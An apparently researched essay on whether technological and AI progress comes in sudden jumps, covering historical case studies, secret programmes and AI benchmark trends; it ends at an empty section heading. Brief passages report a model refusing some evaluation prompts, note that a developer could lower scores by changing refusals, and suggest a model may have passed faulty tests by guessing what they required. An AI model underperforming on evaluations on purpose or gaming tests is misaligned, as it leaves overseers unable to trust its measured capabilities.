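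The researchers tried to guard against gaps in the records. They found no transatlantic speed records for the 15 years before the supersonic airliner Concorde set one in 1973, so they considered how fast an unrecorded flight could have been. A plane built in 1965 later set the record for subsonic aircraft. Even if it had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been around twenty years ahead of the trend. An unrecorded supersonic crossing could overturn this result, but they found no sign of one.

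### The AI trends in the study

Two of the areas studied were in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The rating rose so steadily that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. That year, the Swedish association that runs the ratings moved some programs to a faster computer just as a strong new program arrived. Both changes seem to have contributed to the jump.

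The image-recognition data cover only 2010 to 2012. In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, every team's program mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4%. Two earlier years are too few to establish the shape of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress if the error rate falls linearly, four if its logarithm does, and six if its reciprocal rises linearly.

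These results are weak evidence about current AI. Both series end before today's leading language models, and the study's ten-year threshold is far too coarse for a field in which the top model usually keeps its lead for only weeks. A model three years ahead of trend would be extraordinary today, but the study would not have counted it.

### How much the numbers depend on choices

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so the trends it studied are not typical of technology. It calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. But it often studied only part of a trend's history and may have missed jumps outside that part, which would lower its figures.

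The choice of curve can matter even more. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used British warships, which were nearly as big as the largest ships of the time. In its *Historic trends in ship size*, the *Great Eastern* is 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

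But the warships had grown faster than an exponential. Their capacity fits a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date:

$$\text{capacity}=\left(\frac{1}{c\cdot\text{year}+d}\right)^{1/3}$$

With the constants $c$ and $d$ fitted to the data, the curve for capacity reaches infinity in about 1869. This trend predicts ships of any size by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years early on capacity and 13 on weight, because the curve for weight reaches infinity a little later. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it was a terrible forecast, since ships did not become infinitely large and no ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899.

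In Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study, the size of a jump in the record time for travelling around the world also depends on how progress is measured. The first plane flight to take the record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of trend when measured by days saved and 40.5 years ahead when measured by halvings of the time. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are one year and 27.5 years.

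### A sample of 50 technologies

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged each one quickly, mostly by reading its entry, and decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, including those in printing, radar and transistors. As an example of how quick the judgements were, *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) counts aviation because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them."

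Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four technologies in 50, or roughly 10%. The average wait for a big jump was 88 years, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That is a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that have such a jump, and about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. The match with AI Impacts' 0.1% depends on the starting date. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, which would make his estimate about a tenth as large.

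One dispute was over the guess of a third. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. Applied to all 12, that proportion would give five technologies instead of four, which roughly supports the guess, though the sample is small. It is harder to decide what counts as one technology. "Aviation" covers dozens of inventions, any of which could contain a jump, so the rate for a particular invention should be lower. To check this, Sempere split his list into broad and narrow technologies and found big jumps in 24% of each.

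Another critic thought the exercise was close to useless. The critic argued that with enough archives and hindsight, almost any development looks continuous on some graph, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the other people who had to respond to it. Large ships, for example, may have developed gradually in Europe but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not used hindsight to make developments look continuous. He counted radar as a jump because it progressed so fast, even though it went through several successively better versions during the Second World War.

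### A break in a metric is not the same as a surprise

The critic was asking about surprise, which AI Impacts did not try to measure. Its figures describe breaks in a metric, whether or not anyone knew about them in advance, and one often occurs without the other. Penicillin was one of the most celebrated discoveries of its century, but the researchers found no jump in American syphilis deaths when it arrived. The computer Deep Blue made headlines around the world in 1997 by beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best program did not overtake the best human in the Swedish ratings until 2006. The chance that the public will be surprised in a given year could therefore be much higher than the 0.1% figure.

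Secrecy also doesn't rule out a real jump. Three of the ten events in the table came from secret military work: the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. The Paris Gun was a German cannon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, and its shells rose about 25 miles. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Even so, the best existing gun improved abruptly when Germany built it.

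Nuclear weapons were a jump in the technology itself. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The atomic bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. The Manhattan Project's scientists were less surprised than the public because they had worked towards the bomb for years, but they had no secret explosive with 50 or 500 times the power of TNT. A chart drawn from the project's own records would therefore show the same jump. However, nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power.

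## Secret programmes whose records were later opened

Governments and companies have since opened some of the records of a few secret twentieth-century programmes, so historians can redraw the chart for those programmes with internal dates.

The four cases below are the American atomic bomb, the first Soviet bomb and two discoveries in cryptography. They show how a hidden advance can reach the public all at once, but they are too few to show how often this happens. They are also famous because the secrets turned out to matter. Few people write histories of secret projects that ran a year ahead of the open literature and then came to nothing. The secrecy also came from states at war or in rivalry, which had strong reasons for it. Even IBM, the one company among the secret-keepers, withheld its discovery after talks with a US intelligence agency. A company that sells AI models usually has reasons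 to announce them, so how long these advances stayed hidden doesn't indicate how long an AI advance would.

### The chain reaction of 1942

The physics behind the bomb was public at first. By the spring of 1939, physicists generally knew that a neutron can split a uranium atom and that the split releases perhaps two or three more neutrons. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) quotes a review in which the physicist Enrico Fermi recalled that many thought a chain reaction worth investigating. The work became secret after the war began.

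The project's success depended on the multiplication factor, $k$, which is the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each free neutron already present. The reaction sustains itself if $k$ is above one and dies out if it is below one. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the US government published in August 1945, reports that in the autumn of 1941 nobody could be certain that $k$ would ever pass one.

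Fermi's group could measure $k$ without a working reactor. They stacked graphite and uranium in a "pile" too small to sustain a reaction, put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. From that they calculated $k$ for an infinitely large pile of the same design. In an account reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi counts thirty of these undersized piles.

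| Date | Materials | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial uranium oxide, 2–5% impurities | About 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with under 1% impurities | About 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
| Later in 1942 | Purified oxide, ordinary graphite | 1.032 |
| Later in 1942 | Purified oxide, better graphite | 1.039 |
| Later in 1942 | Uranium metal, best graphite | 1.07 |

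The first three values come from Smyth and the rest from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). Up to July 1942, $k$ rose by roughly 0.015 a month, with no sudden change as it passed one. The series is too short to show that the rate was constant, and each gain came when a purer batch of material arrived. The date when $k$ passed one is slightly uncertain, because Esposito and Pisanti put it in August, with a $k$ of 1.04. But insiders clearly expected $k$ to pass one. On 1 July Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, predicted that pure materials would give a $k$ of 1.04 to 1.05 if the air was removed from the pile.

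That autumn the group built a full-sized pile in Chicago, layer by layer. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading was 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 1,940 at layer 47 and 12,400 at layer 54. On a graph, the foil's radioactivity appears to jump suddenly.

Fermi plotted a more useful number, the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the foil reading, which falls to zero when the reaction becomes self-sustaining. At the same four layers, it was 390, 149, 52 and 9.5. A straight line through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56, and Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The forecast became more accurate as the pile grew. A line through the values for layers 29 and 36 would have put the critical point at layer 49.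 Fermi's plot gave him advance warning that the bondholders in Duffie and Lando's model could not get.

The pile first ran on 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, at about half a watt. Its effective $k$ was only 1.0006, but that figure accounts for neutrons escaping from a pile of finite size, so it isn't directly comparable with the values in the table.

The public learned of all this in August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. This was two years and eight months after the chain reaction, but only three weeks after the project first tested the bomb, on 16 July 1945. The public therefore saw years of fairly smooth progress in one day. It also saw a real jump, because the bomb broke the old trend in explosives even for people who had followed the work from inside. Project scientists had expected something like this. A committee of the National Academy of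 Sciences (1941) had advised the government that explosive fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

### The Soviet test of 1949

Four years later, on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and this time the Americans were the outsiders. According to Lynceans, the device may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki, thanks to Soviet spying. Like DeepSeek's R1, the test showed that a second developer was closer than people had thought, but it did not advance the best bomb technology in the world.

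In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) traces the agency's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946 its analysts expected the bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. In *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Burr found that the analysts repeated the 1953 date in another paper three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

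The most probable date was nearly four years late, and even the earliest was about ten months late. Steury observes that further analysis had made the estimates more precise but less accurate. The British came closer, expecting a bomb by January 1951.

The analysts thought a shortage of good uranium ore was holding the Soviet Union back, and had no direct evidence of the deposits it was already mining in the Ural Mountains. They also underrated espionage. As late as July 1950, the CIA believed that spies in the Manhattan Project had not benefited the Soviet Union.

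Analysts also did not know when the first Soviet reactor had started. In June 1947 they calculated a worst case, in which the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the Americans reached with their first chain reaction in December 1942 and would advance at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months from then to their first test, so the analysts arrived at January 1950. But the Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. The same calculation from that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual Soviet test.

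The American timeline fitted this stretch of the Soviet programme almost perfectly, and the error was in the starting date. Steury, however, argues that American experience was not a valid timeline for the Soviet programme. The close match may be partly luck, since stolen information helped the Soviet programme and poor ore hindered it.

The CIA also discounted good evidence. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure can be used to make uranium metal, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they trusted pre-war geological surveys over the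 shipping figures and concluded that known Soviet ore reserves could not supply the reactors. At least part of the surprise therefore came from a poor forecast rather than Soviet secrecy.

Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. The lag was short because the United States had a surveillance system to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. Soviet leaders wanted the test kept secret and didn't know the system existed, so the announcement probably stunned them, according to *JOE-1* (2009). It is unclear from these records whether Soviet progress was smooth, because they mostly contain what Americans believed about the programme and include no internal Soviet measurements comparable to Fermi's.

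### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it.

James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the question occurred to him in bed one night and that the proof took a few minutes. Finding a practical method took nearly four more years. In 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem from his mentor one afternoon and worked out the basis of a solution overnight.

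In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, $P$ and $Q$, and publishes only their product, $N=PQ$. The sender turns a message $M$ into

$$C=M^N \bmod N$$

where "mod" means taking the remainder after division by $N$. Recovering $M$ is easy for someone who knows the two primes, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find them from $N$ when they are large enough. This is a special case of RSA, the method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977.

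A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976.

| Discovery | GCHQ's internal report | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public-key idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA or a close equivalent | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
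| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The gap shrank with each discovery, although the last figure understates GCHQ's lead because Williamson wrote his report long after he had the idea. The open researchers also found a family of public-key methods, based on the "knapsack problem", that Ellis acknowledges nobody at GCHQ had anticipated. These methods later proved weak.

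Progress inside GCHQ was not smooth. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks said that several colleagues had tried without success and that some thought the idea was crazy. They had no measure like $k$ that they could track as it approached a threshold. GCHQ's cryptographers saw the breakthrough in 1973 and the public saw it in 1977, so secrecy delayed the jump for outsiders but didn't create it.

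The public learned the methods when outside researchers rediscovered them, but GCHQ did not officially confirm that it had found them first until December 1997, nearly 28 years after Ellis's report. Rumours had circulated for years by then. GCHQ declassified the work because Cocks was about to give a public talk on a related subject and it wanted to avoid awkward questions. The evidence comes from the agency's own files, but *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted the claim.

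GCHQ gained little from its early lead. It considered using Cocks's method but decided, correctly in his view, that this would cost too much with the computers of the time. Cocks did not realise how important the method would become. He learned that others had rediscovered it when he happened to read *Scientific American* one lunchtime.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that by 1974 he and his colleagues at IBM knew of what is now called differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack such ciphers.

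DES mixes a message with a secret key over 16 rounds. One operation it uses is XOR, written $\oplus$, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who doesn't know the key $k$ can't follow a single message through this mixing. But suppose the attacker has two messages, $a$ and $b$, encrypted with the same key. Then

$$(a\oplus k)\oplus(b\oplus k)=a\oplus b$$

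The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two mixed messages without knowing either one. Later steps scramble this difference, but some resulting differences are more likely than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use those patterns to work out parts of the key. IBM's team designed the cipher's scrambling tables to make the patterns as unlikely as possible.

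The team published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, they decided that explaining the design would reveal the attack and deprive the country of an advantage.

Other researchers reached the attack in several steps. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a different cipher in 1988. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir presented it as a new type of attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. But they later estimated that breaking the full 16-round version would require the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the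 attacker.

The lag was therefore about 16 years, and it ended when outside researchers rediscovered the attack independently. Coppersmith confirmed only in 1994 that IBM had known of it earlier. He gives the date by which the team knew of the attack but not how they found it, so it is still unknown whether progress inside IBM was smooth.

Outsiders could inspect the published cipher, and some researchers worked out several of its design rules from the tables alone. IBM was hiding a defence against an attack that outsiders had not yet discovered. Many people suspected that the company was hiding something, but they guessed that it was a weakness.

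Other discoveries from the same period may still be secret. Ellis explains that agencies like his normally reveal such work only after showing that further secrecy would bring no benefit, so the open archives leave out whatever is still useful. After Coppersmith's disclosure, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Coppersmith chose not to answer, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*.

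## What benchmark scores over time can show

AI developers have published few internal measurements like Fermi's, so outsiders mostly have to look for jumps in the scores of released models. Those scores show that the public frontier began to rise roughly twice as fast sometime in 2024. They show less clearly whether the frontier also jumped.

### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which tested whether the rate of progress had changed on four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined questions from several mathematics tests, ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath, whose problems typically take a specialist hours to solve. The fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning tasks.

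Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. Another allowed the line to bend once if the data justified it, and a third used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five could grow steeper over time: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the curve that fitted the British warship data well.

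Flexible curves nearly always fit the past better, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the records up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later records. It then repeated the test, adding one record to the fit each time, until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their error over the next six months. To see how fragile the ranking was, it reran the comparison with some of the data left out and counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of the reruns as a joint winner.

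Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. A model with two unconnected lines predicted them best, and its line for reasoning models started higher and climbed two to three times as fast. If that model is right, reasoning models brought both a jump and faster growth. But several of the steepening curves, which show progress speeding up without a jump, predicted the metrics nearly as well. Epoch AI therefore could not determine a precise growth rate.

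The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers used more computing power for each answer, had models write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Benchmark scores don't show how much each change contributed.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its scores best. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The other three metrics focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks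 that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Why the dates need care

More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster. Suppose capability rises by one point a month, and a developer releases its newest model every six months for two years and then every month for a third year. The best available score, averaged over each year, is 3 points, then 15, then 29.5. The yearly gain rises from 12 points to 14.5, an apparent acceleration of about 20%, only because the average age of the best available model fell from three months to two weeks.

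Interpolation removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, instead of holding the score flat until a new model arrives. In the example, the averages become 6, 18 and 30, a gain of 12 points each time.

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways: using only the models that set a record, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best available score on each day, and the interpolated score on each day. Its main conclusions held in all four. The check mattered because releases became more frequent at about the time progress sped up. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 13 reasoning models that set records came 53 days apart on average, whereas GPT-4 had held the record for a year.

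Interpolation is a good way to measure the pace of progress, but it can hide a single jump because it spreads each gain evenly over the time since the previous score. A technical jump at the end of a quiet year would look like twelve months of steady progress.

### How large the change was

An earlier, simpler analysis by Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024, and the slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The uncertainty was wide, with 90% ranges of 6 to 11 points a year for the old slope and 13 to 18 for the new one, and the date could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Growth in the time horizon also sped up by 40% from October 2024.

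The September 2026 data show gains of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models. The trend line for models without reasoning now starts with the long period when GPT-4 led, and this flat start probably explains part of the drop from 8 points a year to 6.

The April date is odd, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months later, in September 2024. But a jump in September could produce a bend in April, because the two lines must meet and can fit a jump only by bending earlier. In the newest data, two separate lines would cross in early February 2024 if the reasoning line were extended back that far.

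The jump is harder to measure than the change in slope. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 points and the old line at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the old rate. But o1-mini's own score of 136.6 has a 90% range of 133.0 to 138.0, so the model could be anywhere from under one month to ten months ahead of the old line. o1 provided stronger evidence in December, when it scored 142.7, above the old trend's 90% prediction interval for that date, which ended at 139.2.

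Since then the frontier has followed a straight line, with no sign of a second break. The highest score in the September 2026 data is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. By mid-August no model had beaten it, and the trend line had reached 164.5. The frontier was therefore a little under two months behind trend, which is well within the usual scatter.

### How soon an acceleration shows

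These analyses depend on joining old and new benchmarks correctly. For example, an old model might score 12% on an easier test and a middle model 88%. On a harder test, the middle model might score 27% and a new model 73%. Assuming for simplicity that both tests have a slope of one, the ECI equation puts the middle model four units above the old one and the new model two units above the middle one. The new model is therefore six units above the old one, although the two have no test in common.

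Errors in such a chain add up, so Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They then tested how quickly their method would detect a real acceleration. They simulated capabilities that rose steadily until a chosen date and at least twice as fast afterward. They gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added noise. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years.

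With realistic noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise increased eightfold. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

However, the method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions, so an alarm is weak evidence of acceleration. If an observer thought there was a 20% chance of an acceleration, and the method never missed a real one, an alarm should raise that to only 40%. On real scores, Ho and colleagues found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of their threshold of a doubling.

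### False plateaus and false jumps

Combining benchmarks correctly doesn't fix the flaws in individual benchmarks. The most familiar flaw is saturation. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, an advance that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. Steady progress therefore looks slow when a benchmark is new, fast when scores are in the middle of the range, and slow again as they approach 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A gain that large can come from ordinary progress through the steep part of the curve.

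Broken test items can lower the maximum attainable score without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Automated tests check each fix. For nearly a year the best scores hardly moved, although models were becoming much more useful to programmers. OpenAI then audited 138 of the tasks and published the results in February 2026.

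The blog post *How good is Mythos?* quotes the audit, which found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks examined. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code and rejected other correct fixes. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that a model could only guess.

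The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, which explains the plateau. Then Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend. It failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the solutions in training, although Anthropic denies that memorisation is the main explanation. Either way, the ten months are a poor measure of its ability because the plateau had flattened the trend.

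FrontierMath had even more errors. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced a revision that addressed errors in 42%. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A chart that combined scores from the first version with scores from the second would show a jump in June 2026 that came from the revision rather than from better models.

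Scores also depend on how evaluators run a test. The Decoder describes an Epoch AI experiment in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science questions, depending on the settings. Claude Fable 5 raised a newer problem because it refuses some prompts, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself but fell significantly where evaluators counted refusals as failures. A developer can therefore lower a model's score by changing which prompts it refuses.

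Training on test material has the opposite effect. A model that has seen the answers, or many similar questions, gains more on the test than in general ability. Reusing old questions makes this more likely, and *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% of them reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with those on which they hadn't. Models did better on the published ones by the equivalent of two to three months of progress, but random splits often produced differences almost as large. This is reassuring about the index as a whole, though individual benchmarks could still be affected.

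### The dispute over emergent abilities

All-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress until a model succeeds completely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. The success rate therefore rose from zero to three in ten, although the best attempt improved by only four steps.

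An earlier dispute was about the same point. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that larger language models had and small ones lacked. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the steep rise often came from the metric. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so gradual gains on each digit can look like a sudden gain on the whole answer. The same applies to a 100-step job that any single mistake ruins. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how far each was from the correct one, the curves became much smoother.

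One reply was that users need the right answer, so an answer with four correct digits out of five is no use to them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied with evidence in 2024, finding tasks on which models stayed at chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt found in experiments that emergence gradually faded as models received more training on the kind of task being tested.

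The metric therefore explains many of the sharp rises, but probably not all. The dispute was also about model size, and a sharp rise with size doesn't have to mean a sharp rise over time. If developers release models of every intermediate size, the public sees each stage of the rise.

### Scales without natural units

A deeper objection is that capability has no natural unit, so nobody can show that a point on the ECI means the same amount of capability at 130 as at 150. The equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. Let $C$ be capability on their scale, and let $D=g(C)$ be another scale that keeps all models in the same order but stretches the upper end. Then

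$$\frac{dD}{dt}=g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

If $C$ rises steadily and $g$ gets steeper, $D$ accelerates. For example, when the logarithm of the time horizon rises steadily, the time horizon in hours grows exponentially. Whether the same models show acceleration can therefore depend on which scale is used.

The strongest form of the objection concerns the tests themselves. Of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues list, 22, more than half, came out in April 2024 or later. Many of them test mathematics, programming or long computer tasks, which suit reasoning models. The tests therefore changed at about the same time as the models. METR's time horizon also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, which could distort its scale where the two sets meet. In that case, both indices might show an acceleration in 2024 because of a shared artefact.

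A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. The slope of the rescaling, $g'(C)$, is the same just before and just after a sudden change, so the ratio of the new slope to the old is the same on both scales. This is of limited help, because the steepening curves fitted Epoch AI's data almost as well as a break did, and because a change of tests could put a corner in the scale itself.

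Ho and colleagues' own checks offer some support. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the overall pace stayed within about 20% of their main estimate in nearly all cases. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. But these checks concern the overall pace and fit more than the break in 2024. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no change of pace, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The same result would follow if the objection were right or if reasoning models had improved most at the tasks developers trained them for.

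The order of the models is safer evidence, because it doesn't depend on the units. In Epoch AI's data, it took 38 days for another developer to beat GPT-4o's May 2024 score, and 84 days for another developer to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June score. It took 130 days for another developer's model, DeepSeek's R1, to beat o1-mini's September score. OpenAI seems to have had something in September 2024 that its rivals needed several months to match. This suggests a technical jump, though a modest one, since GPT-4's lead had lasted much longer.

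### What release dates leave out

All these charts use release dates, so they track the best public models and can't show when a developer first had a capability. OpenAI had its first reasoning model for some months before the public did, so the jump in its internal capabilities must have come earlier than the jump on the chart.

Even so, the public scores can rule out earlier disclosure as the explanation for most of the change in slope. The reasoning line rose by almost 25 points in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, which would have taken about 46 months at the old rate. For a shorter disclosure lag to explain the difference, the lag would have had to fall by 25 months, but Buck and Anders put it at only seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1. Earlier disclosure could more easily explain a single step of nine months, but only if developers had previously held back their best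 models for at least that long.

Scores for released models may not show the current pace of progress inside developers. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic includes a trend on the company's own version of the ECI. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

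## Claude Mythos Preview: was it a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because Anthropic published both when its staff began using the model and when it announced it to the public. Estimates of how far the model was ahead of the trend range from less than one month to about seven months. They differ mainly because they measure different things. Some compare the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, while others include every developer's models. Some cover general ability and others only cybersecurity, and some rely on tests of an unfinished version.

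### The dates

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected partners access |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 to partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public |
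| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 |

Opus 4.6, part of Anthropic's flagship Opus line, was the company's best model before Mythos Preview. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) again reported no advance beyond Mythos Preview. For two months, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and sold the public only models it ranked lower.

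That changed on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic explained that they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The public could therefore use a model of this class 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first did, and nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced.

The release lag for general ability ended in June, but most users still didn't have the cybersecurity skills in September. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was then routing most flagged requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, so the two models performed almost identically on cybersecurity tasks.

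### The estimates side by side

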